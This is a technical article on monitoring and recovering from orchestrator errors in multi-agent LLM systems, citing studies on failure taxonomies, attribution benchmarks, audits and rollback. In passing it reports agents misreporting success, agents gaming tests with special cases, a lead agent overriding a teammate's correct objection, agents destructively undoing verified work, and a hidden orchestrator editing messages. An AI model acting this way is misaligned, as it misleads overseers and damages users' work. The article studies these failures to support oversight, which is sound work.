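| Full report | The report as it arrived, not a summary |
| Evidence seen | The rest of the context, the tool results and the saved copies of the regulation |
| Verdict | Accept, on the first attempt |
| Stated reason | "Both sources are official and the quotations match" |
| Later outcome | Three weeks later, the regulator asked for a certificate |

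Many logs keep only what each agent wrote, so they don't show whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing information helps in finding the step that caused a failure. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with complete traces. A small program between the agents and the model provider saved every request and reply. An LLM that searched the complete traces for the failed step was right in 30% of cases. It was right in 19% without the agents' inputs, and in 17% without the task instructions and system description as well.

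The stated reason is the least trustworthy item in the table. The orchestrator generates it like any other text, so it can be plausible yet have little to do with the verdict. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither a log of behaviour nor an explanation given afterwards reveals what changed an agent's conclusion. It proposes that systems record, for each claim, its evidence and source, what changed and what caused the change. That would help, but if the orchestrator fills in the cause, that entry has the same problem as the stated reason.

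An engineer can test the orchestrator's stated reason for a verdict by editing the stored input. If the stated reason for accepting a report is that the quotations match, the engineer changes one quotation so that it no longer matches and resubmits the report ten times. If the orchestrator accepts it as often as before, the match probably didn't matter. The test is not conclusive, because some other fact in the report may have been enough for acceptance on its own.

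### A monitoring routine

A team can monitor the orchestrator's verdicts on a fixed set of test reports, the rates at which it accepts, redoes and escalates live work, and the results of random audits. Each misses changes that another reveals. To illustrate, we can reuse the orchestrator from the worked example with 200 reports, which accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 10% of right work, and assume that its delegates normally err on 5% of tasks.

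| What has changed | Wrong test reports accepted, out of 40 | Live reports accepted | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| Delegates err on 20% of tasks | 8 | 76% | 5.3% |
| Orchestrator accepts 60% of wrong work | 24 | 88.5% | 3.4% |
| Delegates err on 20%, and orchestrator accepts 72.5% of wrong work | 29 | 86.5% | 16.8% |

The acceptance rate falls sharply when the delegates get worse. It barely rises when the orchestrator becomes three times as lenient, because there is little wrong work to accept. In the last row the two changes cancel exactly, so a team that watched only the acceptance rate would see no change even though a sixth of the work it accepted was wrong.

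**Fixed test reports.** The team resubmits the same reports every night and after every known update. Suppose it uses 100 reports, and on an ordinary night an average of three verdicts differ from the usual ones. Nine or more would differ by chance on about 0.3% of nights, or roughly once a year, so nine is a reasonable alarm level. After an alarm, the engineer reruns the changed reports several times to see whether the new verdicts persist. The alert should list the reports and the direction of each change, since nine new acceptances are more worrying than nine new requests for sources.

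**Live rates.** If the orchestrator judges 500 first attempts a week and accepts 86.5% of them on average, random variation will almost always keep the weekly rate between 82% and 91%. Real weeks vary more because the tasks differ, so the team should set its limits from its own past weeks. It should count first attempts separately, because a system that repeats each step until something passes will eventually accept nearly every step. It should also set an alarm for a falling escalation rate, because the orchestrator may have begun to decide cases that it used to pass to a person.

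**Random audits.** Someone checks a random sample of accepted work against the evidence. If the share of accepted work that is wrong is w, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − w)ⁿ. The largest w that would still give a clean audit 5% of the time is

w = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3 ÷ n. A hundred audited acceptances without a single error therefore still allow an error rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence.

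| Acceptances audited | Upper limit if the audit finds no errors | Upper limit if it finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The same arithmetic gives an alarm level of four errors in a monthly audit of 100 acceptances. With 1.2% of accepted work wrong, the audit would reach that level in only 3% of months. If the delegates' error rate climbed to 30%, 8.7% of accepted work would be wrong, and the audit would reach it 98% of the time. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the share of accepted work that is wrong rose from 1.2% to 3%, the alarm would go off in only about a third of months, so the team would need about three months on average to notice.

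### Measures beyond average success

Two orchestrators with the same average can differ in ways that matter to an owner. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups, borrowed from how engineers assess aircraft and nuclear reactors.

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task agree in their outcome, the kinds of action taken, the order of actions, and the cost |
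| Robustness | How much of its normal success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores the maximum of 1. A team can apply the measure to an orchestrator by defining p as the share of runs in which it accepts a given report. As with flip rates, a small number of runs makes the agent look more consistent, on average, than it is. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success averages 0.2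 instead of 0. An early preprint of the paper had a mistake in this calculation, so a team should use the version published at the ICML conference.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time and behaves well otherwise would still have an excellent average.

The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Reliability rose only a little over that period, and barely at all on the research tasks. The agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They handled tool failures well but often had trouble with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study tested single agents, so its results are not direct evidence about verdicts on delegates' reports.

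The finding on confidence matters most for an orchestrator, because many teams would like to escalate only the verdicts it is unsure about. That works only if the orchestrator is less confident when it is wrong. Recent models were better at this in customer service but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest were worse than their predecessors. Before relying on such a rule, a team should use the answer key to check whether the orchestrator's stated confidence is lower on its wrong verdicts.

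The same study recommends that organisations set minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot to live use, repeat the tests as conditions change, investigate incidents, and hold agents that act without human approval to higher standards. Regulators in older industries already impose limits of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, which no orchestrator running on a hosted language model is likely to do. SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for safety systems, requires that a rarely used system fail dangerously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the cases where it is needed. By the audit formula, a team would need to audit about 30,000 acceptances without finding an error to support such a claim, so sampling can't replace checking each case when an action is high-stakes.

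### The same result by a different route

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, argues that a team of agents can do flawless work while its internal behaviour is badly disturbed. The experiment consisted of 365 sessions, each with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader, some had no leader, and others had a hidden orchestrator that edited messages, which reached the other agents as "policy updates".

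In 125 of the sessions, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group flagged at least one, and each error was found in at least 98% of these sessions. In another 180 sessions, the groups discussed an ethical dilemma under pressure. Among groups with extensive ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher on an index of "dissociation" than those with a visible leader. The index rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words.

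The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The flawless work and the disturbed behaviour come from different tasks, so no session showed both. The keyword search that scored the reviews also found matches in all 60 sessions where the specification had no planted errors, so a group with nothing to find would have passed. The groups probably did find the errors, because keywords for the planted contradiction appeared about six times as often when it was present. The hidden orchestrator directed 44% of its actions to itself, compared with 11% for the other agents, but it had been told in its instructions that the members could not directly see its statements, which alone might explain the difference.

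*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) describes two agents that fix a bug. One writes special cases for the inputs that failed and the other repairs the cause, but both pass every test. An orchestrator can likewise reach the right verdict by opening the sources or by trusting a confident tone, and the second method will fail as soon as a confident report is wrong. Tracking how many sources the orchestrator opens before it accepts a report is therefore useful, because that number can drop well before the audits find more errors.

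### Sorting failures by kind

Sorting the failures found by audits and alarms by type shows which repairs would prevent the most failures. The best-known scheme for this is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Experts examined 150 traces and grouped the failures into 14 modes. Their agreement on the labels was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full collection has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks.

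Five of the modes concern system design, such as an agent that disobeys the task's specification. Six concern coordination: restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. The remaining three concern verification and describe an orchestrator's mistakes most directly. The definitions follow *Aegis* (2025), which uses the same scheme.

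| Mode | Definition | In the coffee-grinder report |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | An agent declares the task complete before it has met all the requirements | The orchestrator stops while the question about the certificate is still open |
| Missing verification | An agent skips a necessary check | It accepts the safety report without opening the regulation |
| Incorrect verification | An agent carries out a check that does not test the right thing | It confirms that the quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the claim |

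*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by three newer models and found that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because a check that passes a wrong result must have been faulty. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also included a faulty check that did no harm, so a run's success is only weak evidence that its verdicts were sound.

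MAST does not fit every failure well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each hold private information and adds a failure mode called "detection without consequence". In one simulated security incident, an analyst agent saw from its own records that the lead agent had isolated the wrong computer. It named the right one and cited the evidence. The lead replied that it could not authorise a change and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own record. A monitor that counts detected errors would have scored this as a success, so anyone reviewing a trace also has to check what the orchestrator did with each objection.

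Monitoring software may not cover verdicts. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring agents in real time, deals mainly with specification and coordination failures and leaves verification largely to future work.

Traces can also show how often the orchestrator itself causes errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of all errors across three experiments and caught 41% to 48%. The human on the team also introduced a few, including a wrong data folder that the lead agent corrected. Chen and colleagues attribute a smaller share, 18% to 29% of failures, to the orchestrator or planner. They count only the single step that decided each failure, whereas the X-ray study counts every error, including corrected ones.

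Agents correct or work around many errors before an orchestrator could act on them. *MASIF* (2026) tracked hidden errors inside runs and found that the agent responsible corrected 20.3% of them and worked around another 14.3%. An orchestrator or planner redirected the work after 9.8%, and other agents repaired 1.4%. The 9.8% is not a catch rate, because its base includes errors that agents had already fixed. Still, these figures suggest that delegates' own corrections do more to keep a run on course than the orchestrator does.

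### Finding the responsible agent and step

MAST describes the kind of failure but not where it began. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible. A person can do this by reading the trace, but *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that this becomes impractical as runs get longer and agents depend more on each other. Researchers therefore test automatic methods and report how often each method identifies the right agent and how often it identifies the right step. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in a run, and the method doesn't have to find which of those actions caused the failure.

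Which step is responsible for a failure depends on the definition. Suppose the safety delegate reads an outdated regulation at step 4 and the orchestrator accepts its report at step 7. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual definition, under which the responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here, that is step 4. Chen and colleagues choose the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch the error, they blame the step where that agent missed it, which here is step 7. A team that blames step 4 might give the delegate a better assignment, while one that blames step 7 might make the orchestrator stricter. A team should choose a definition before it compares tools or counts how many failures are each agent's fault.

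Experts disagree even when they use the same definition. On their first pass, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, both below the conventional threshold of 0.8. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this ambiguity by keeping several experts' answers, with their reasons, instead of requiring a single answer.

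The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs and recorded only the agents' outputs. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *RecordRoute*. They trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by the words and word fragments in them, and tested it on TraceElephant, on 126 failures from the CatchBench benchmark, and on Who&When Pro, where researchers had planted the errors.

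| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first results | LLM, outputs only | 51–54% | 12.5–13.5% |
| TraceElephant | LLM, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | LLM, complete traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | LLM, complete traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | RecordRoute | – | 27.1% |
| CatchBench | RecordRoute | – | 37.5% |
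| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | RecordRoute | 85.1% | 88.5% |

These methods name the right step in about a third of natural failures. On TraceElephant, the LLM was also given the correct final answer. Without it, accuracy on complete traces fell from 30.3% to 26.1%, about the same as RecordRoute's. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher accuracy. Its best method, which discards irrelevant parts of the trace before an LLM reads it, named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

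The 88.5% on planted errors is a poor guide to real use. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words of each step, a version of their program still found 86.8% of the planted errors, so it may have learned to detect traces of the planting more than mistakes in the work. It also did much worse on agent frameworks it had not seen in training, finding the right step in 49.0% of runs. Always choosing the last step was right in 49.4%.

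Early errors are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, Chen and colleagues' method found the step that caused the failure in 52% of cases when it lay in the last third of the run, and in 8% when it lay in the first third. Most of that system's failures began early, with the orchestrator's plan. A bad plan looks reasonable until something later goes wrong, and by then the trace is full of errors that follow from it. Jin and colleagues found that the responsible step is also hard to identify from a language model's internal representations, which differ little between that step and the ones around it. Training a program to separate these representations improved accuracy on the two parts of Who&When by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points over the best competing method.

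Automatic attribution is more useful for drawing up a shortlist. On CatchBench, whose runs average about nine steps, RecordRoute's top three contained the right step in 77.8% of cases, against 34.6% for random choice. An engineer can then test each candidate by correcting it and rerunning everything that follows. Because runs vary, a single successful rerun proves little, so the engineer also needs to rerun from the same step without the correction. If the run succeeds in nine of ten reruns with the correction and two of ten without it, the step very likely mattered. Reruns should use a copy of the system so that they don't send a second payment or place a second order.

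### Language models that read the logs

Nobody can read thousands of traces, so many teams have another LLM read them. That LLM is also a judge and has the orchestrator's weaknesses. It reads long passages written by agents that often report success they have not achieved, and confident wording can sway it too. If it comes from the same model family as the orchestrator, it may misread the same passages.

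Log readers also disagree. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judges the same final answers and correct solutions and asked why each run had failed. Their explanations differed in the details even though they used identical definitions of failure. Ordinary error alerts don't resolve these disagreements, because many failed runs finish without an error message.

A judge can mistake a report of an error for a hallucination, which is especially damaging in a system that depends on honest reports. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study of three agents that planned a trip together. The researchers had planted errors, such as a booking agent that named the wrong destination and airport. When another agent pointed out the wrong airport, the judge marked its message as a hallucination because it mentioned the false fact. A team that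 ranked its delegates by such scores would penalise the ones that report problems.

A model's accuracy in finding the failed step depends on how it receives the log, but no one method is always best. On TraceElephant, a model found the right step in 28.1% of cases when it read the whole trace at once and in 16.7% when it read step by step. On Who&When, step-by-step reading had worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that TraceElephant's longer traces overloaded the model as the text accumulated. RecordRoute correctly identified all three of the agent, the step and the kind of error in 77.5% of runs when it classified the error from the selected step alone. This fell to 69.3% when it used the whole trace, where later consequences obscured the error. It may therefore help to have a log reader choose a suspect step first and then examine that step on its own.

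Like the orchestrator, a log reader needs to be calibrated against human judgments of failures from the team's own system, because scores on planted errors are a poor guide to performance on real ones. The labelled set should include runs in which a delegate correctly reported someone else's mistake. The random audits should also include some runs that the reader marked as clean, to show what it misses.

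## Recovering from a wrong verdict

How to recover from a wrong verdict depends on whether the orchestrator accepted a bad report or rejected a good one. If it wrongly accepts a report that coffee grinders need no certificate, for example, another delegate may write a launch plan and order stock on that basis. Recovery from a false acceptance has to correct all the later work that relied on the error. After a false rejection, a delegate redoes or abandons good work, and may break it in the process. Recovery then has to protect that work and correct whatever rejected it.

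### After a false acceptance

1. **Stop the dependent work.** The program pauses every delegate whose assignment used the accepted report and blocks pending orders, payments and messages. Unrelated work can continue.
2. **Find the last state known to be good.** The trace helps to locate the step that failed, and the team goes back to the saved state before it. A test or a person must have checked that state against outside evidence. An earlier acceptance by the orchestrator is not enough.
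3. **Repair or reassign the step.** The new assignment has to contain something the old one lacked, such as the text of the amendment that the delegate missed.
4. **Recheck everything downstream.** This includes work that looks right, because a sound launch plan may still assume the wrong certificate rule.
5. **Escalate after a set number of tries.** The person should receive the client's request, the failed attempts and a list of the affected work.

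Rechecking is much easier if the system has recorded which steps used which results. *CausalFlow* (2026) logs these links while an agent runs, but after a repair it conservatively reruns every later step. That wastes work when delegates run in parallel, since research on competitors doesn't depend on the safety report. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead rolls back to the earliest step that conflicts with the new information. This method matched the quality of a full restart and discarded about a tenth as much finished work. The paper tests it on requests that users change midway, but correcting an error raises the same problem.

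Reopening too much can also do harm. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 recorded failures on a commercial platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one incident, two components were at fault, but the platform reopened five because their tests covered the same scenario. Agents then broke working code in the other three. The repair list should include only work that used the wrong result, not everything on the same subject.

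### Faults that a retry does not repair

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested which faults an agent can recover from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result, so a program could check the final number. The researchers wrote one of five faults into the prompts, with 30 runs per fault. They then repeated the test with the same arithmetic presented as a loan application passing from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

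| Fault | Right final answer, arithmetic | Right final answer, loan version |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The assignment is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% |
| Delegates' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the agent did the sum by hand. Anthropic similarly reports that telling an agent in its Research feature that a tool is failing, and letting it adapt, works surprisingly well. When the assignment was ambiguous, the agent sometimes guessed the intended operation. It never recovered from the other three faults, which produced no error message. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern on the arithmetic version, except that Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs.

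Some runs had a policy of retrying failed steps. For the three hidden faults, retrying reproduced the error and delayed its detection, because the fault was still in the prompt. An orchestrator that responds to a bad report by telling its delegate to redo the same assignment puts the delegate in the same position.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far an error spread in chains of different lengths.

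| Stages in the chain | Later stages corrupted, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 4.67 |

These averages cover the three hidden faults and ambiguous assignments. The hidden faults corrupted every later stage at every length, and tool failures corrupted none.

The researchers acknowledge that part of this follows from the design. Each stage takes its input from the one before, so a wrong number reaches the end unless the agent corrects it. A single agent also played all the roles, and prompts simulated the faults of a real team. The researchers argue that the shift in rates between the two versions reflects real model behaviour. That holds for tool failures and ambiguous assignments, but the hidden faults scored zero in both versions, so the comparison gives little evidence about them.

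In a follow-up test, an agent had permission to correct anything that looked wrong, and in some runs it also received a correct value from an earlier stage. With that value, it recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. Without it, recovery fell to 8%, about the same as with no permission. An orchestrator told to "look out for errors" will probably gain little unless it also has a checked result to compare against.

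### Matching the repair to the fault

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, describe an orchestrator that classifies each failure and picks a repair to match. Their main experiment was a simulation of 100 invented tasks, with simulated tools and a fixed program in place of a live model. It compared five recovery policies at fault levels from zero to 50% per tool step:

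| Policy | Success, all fault levels | Success, two highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% |
| Alternating reasoning and action (ReAct-style) | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| New plan after each failure | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| Matched repair ("self-healing") | 98.8% | 97.3% |

The gain varied with the type of fault. The next table covers only runs in which a fault occurred.

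| Fault | Matched repair | Success, retry only | Success, matched repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | Use an equivalent tool, or plan around it | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| Malformed output | Ask for a corrected output | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Partial response | Ask for the missing part, or use another tool | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Changed data format | Rewrite the request to fit | 62.7% | 89.6% |
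| Outdated information | Search again | 73.1% | 100% |
| Contradictory evidence | Consult an independent source | 85.7% | 100% |

Retrying worked far better here than in OrchestraBench because the simulation redrew its faults for each attempt, so even outdated information had often disappeared by the second try. A busy server behaves like this, but an old regulation in a delegate's context stays there until someone replaces it, so OrchestraBench is the better guide for that kind of fault.

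The simulation also included tools that returned wrong but plausible answers. Policies without a verifier passed on such answers in 13% to 18% of cases, while the self-healing orchestrator with a verifier passed on none. But the verifier used each task's success criteria, which amounts to having the answer key, so this result shows that the repairs work once an error is detected.

The live-model runs were much smaller, covering 15 tasks. A real model chose the tools and wrote the answers, but the tools were still local and the faults still planted. All 90 runs ended with the right answer under all three policies. Matched repair and replanning each recorded a recovery in 46.7% of runs, compared with 20% for retrying. In a separate comparison, 29 of 30 runs succeeded with the verifier off and all 30 succeeded with it on. The list of repairs is a sensible starting point for a team's own rules,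 but its advantage over replanning has so far appeared only in simulation.

### After a false rejection

A false rejection is easy to overlook because the system seems to be working carefully. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that judged finished retail tasks. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, so about one rejection in six hit good work. The steps are the same as before, but they apply to different things:

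1. **Stop the redo** and any work that relies on the rejection, such as a search for a replacement supplier.
2. **Keep the rejected version.** It may be the last good state, and a redo must not overwrite it.
3. **Repair the check, or reassign the verdict** to a different judge that can open the evidence.
4. **Recheck what followed.** Other delegates may have worked around the missing result, and the same check may have rejected other good reports.
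5. **Escalate after two rejections for the same reason.** The person needs the work itself as well as the reason for rejecting it.

Keeping the rejected version matters because agents often give in to unfounded criticism. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models correct, verified work and then a message that wrongly blamed it for a later problem. The agents had evidence supporting the work but could not access the facts that would have settled the matter. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol removed a website's approved security certificate, which took the site off HTTPS, even though it had recognised that no replacement existed.

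A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent reversed verified work cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% for the two models tested. Software that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action cut it to 11.9%. Every accusation in the experiment was false, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same rule would protect bad work from a justified rejection. An orchestrator can also reduce the problem by naming the exact fault and its evidence in every rejection, since a bare "this is wrong, redo it" is close to the accusations in the experiment.

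### When the check itself is wrong

Shaikh and colleagues found twelve incidents in which the platform's own checks blocked correct work. In the most damaging one, the platform had misdiagnosed a fault and limited the repairing agent to the wrong files. The agent could not read or change the file that contained the defect. It used 107 turns without getting any change accepted, and the component was lost.

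In another incident, a check tested whether a finished application responded properly. The application's services expected identity information from a gateway, but the check recognised only a different login method, so it sent no identity information. The services correctly refused its requests, and the check counted each refusal as a defect. The platform made six rounds of repairs in about an hour, and the finding was byte-for-byte identical each time.

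That repetition is a warning sign, because a real repair normally changes the evidence, for example by reducing the number of failing tests. If a delegate has changed its work and the check returns the same finding, the delegate may have changed the wrong thing, or the check may be measuring something that no repair can affect. If the delegate resubmits the same work and evidence, it may have ignored the criticism, or it may have found nothing to fix. The orchestrator can't tell which of these happened from two identical submissions, but they are a good reason to examine the check before requesting a third.

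The simplest way to test a check is to run it on work known to be right, as with the repair checks in *Incident-Arena*. In *VerifierBench* (2026), where models wrote checks for agents' tasks, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every example for their task, good or bad. One correct example per task would have exposed these checks. At each startup, the platform in *Agent Mesh* now runs 13 checks on known good work, which takes about 36 milliseconds, and does not start if any check fails.

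An orchestrator's verdict can change by chance, so it needs a slightly different test. If the orchestrator accepts the same report on its third submission, that doesn't mean the first two rejections were wrong. A verdict from a second judge with access to the sources is better evidence.

The comparison also has to use evidence that changes as the repair progresses. The same platform had a detector for stalled repairs that compared the name of the failing check between rounds. The name never changed, so the detector marked every such repair as stalled in its third round. In one run it stopped an agent that had gone from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, and the run fell from six finished components to three. A detector should compare the failing tests or the stated reasons for rejection.

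Shaikh and colleagues diagnosed failures on their own platform and recorded the ones that seemed worth writing down, so the incidents don't show how common faulty checks are. The platform also checks its agents unusually strictly, mostly with ordinary code. A looser system would block less good work and let more bad work through.

### Saved states

A saved state lets a system go back to the point before an error without repeating the earlier work. Anthropic's Research feature saves its progress regularly and resumes from where an error occurred, because starting again is expensive and frustrates users.

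*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) saves both the agent's context and its files before each decision by the model. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point, and the software then restores both and adds a note on what the failed attempt taught. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Among 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 30%, compared with 8% for continuing from where they had stopped. However, the agents received accurate feedback on the next unmet requirement after each submission, which an orchestrator with a faulty verdict would not provide.

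The system has to restore all the parts together:

| What the system restored | Success |
|---|---|
| Context and files, with the note | 87.8% |
| Files and the note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Nothing (the agent simply continued) | 62.2% |
| Context and files, without the note | 51.2% |
| Context and the note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files did worst. The agent then had a history from before the error and files from after it.

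*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found the same danger in editing agents' histories directly. In its experiments, another model took over from agents that had entered a wrong value. The new model got 66% of upcoming entries right when a truthful note gave the error and the right value, compared with 51% when the note was neutral. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value, while the wrong one remained in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Most of the truthful note's benefit was on the entry it named, so a correction should list every affected item. An orchestrator that discovers a false acceptance should leave the original verdict in the record and add the correction next to it.

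### Actions that must not run twice

No saved state can recall an email. AgentRewind restores files in its workspace, and anything an agent has done outside it stays done. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four kinds, which call for different treatment before a redo:

| Kind | Example | Before a redo |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (repeating it changes nothing further) | Setting a grinder's price to €40 | Run it again |
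| Reversible | Editing the market report | Restore the saved version |
| Compensable (another action can offset it) | Ordering 50 sample grinders | Find out whether the order exists, and cancel it if it is wrong |
| Irreversible | Emailing the regulator | Ask a person, who may send a correction |

A false rejection is especially risky here because "redo" can result in a duplicate order. In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues told agents that a completed database entry had failed and that no data had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 made the entry again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the message truthfully reported success.

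According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if the action is idempotent, or if the service removes duplicates. Checking for the action's effect before retrying does not always meet the first condition, because the check can miss a request that is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services that charge customers, send messages and start software updates. When an action had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, and both requests took effect in 56% of runs.

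The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request. The service carries out the request once for each key and answers any repeat with the original result. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Code should therefore create one key per intended action, store it where a rewind won't reset it, and attach it to every attempt. The orchestrator can't rely on reports to reveal duplicates, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs that had produced one.

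### Limits on tries and spending

A low limit on resubmissions is safer, because each resubmission of a wrong report is another chance for a false acceptance. In Suresh Babu and Agrawal's simulation, matched repair succeeded in 94.0% of runs with one recovery attempt, 97.8% with two and 99.2% with three. Two or three attempts therefore gave most of the benefit, even with faults that often disappeared by themselves.

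A single limit on repairs for the whole run is too crude. The *Agent Mesh* platform sets separate limits for the run, each component, each specific failure, each repair method and each agent session. If only individual failures had limits, a series of different failures in one component could use up all the effort. A limit on the component alone would let one recurring failure use up the attempts that other repairs need. When repairs stop making progress, the platform can allow one more round with a stronger model before it gives up.

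Error counts also miss some loops. One of the platform's verifiers made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes before a person stopped it. Every call succeeded, so no error alarm could go off. The system should therefore also count steps that change nothing. Zhuang and colleagues, for instance, end a run when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

For the market report, a team might allow two redos per report, then one attempt by a different delegate with a new assignment, all under a fixed spending limit for the run. Code should enforce these limits. If the last attempt fails, the program keeps the finished parts, marks the missing one as unresolved and passes the case to a person.
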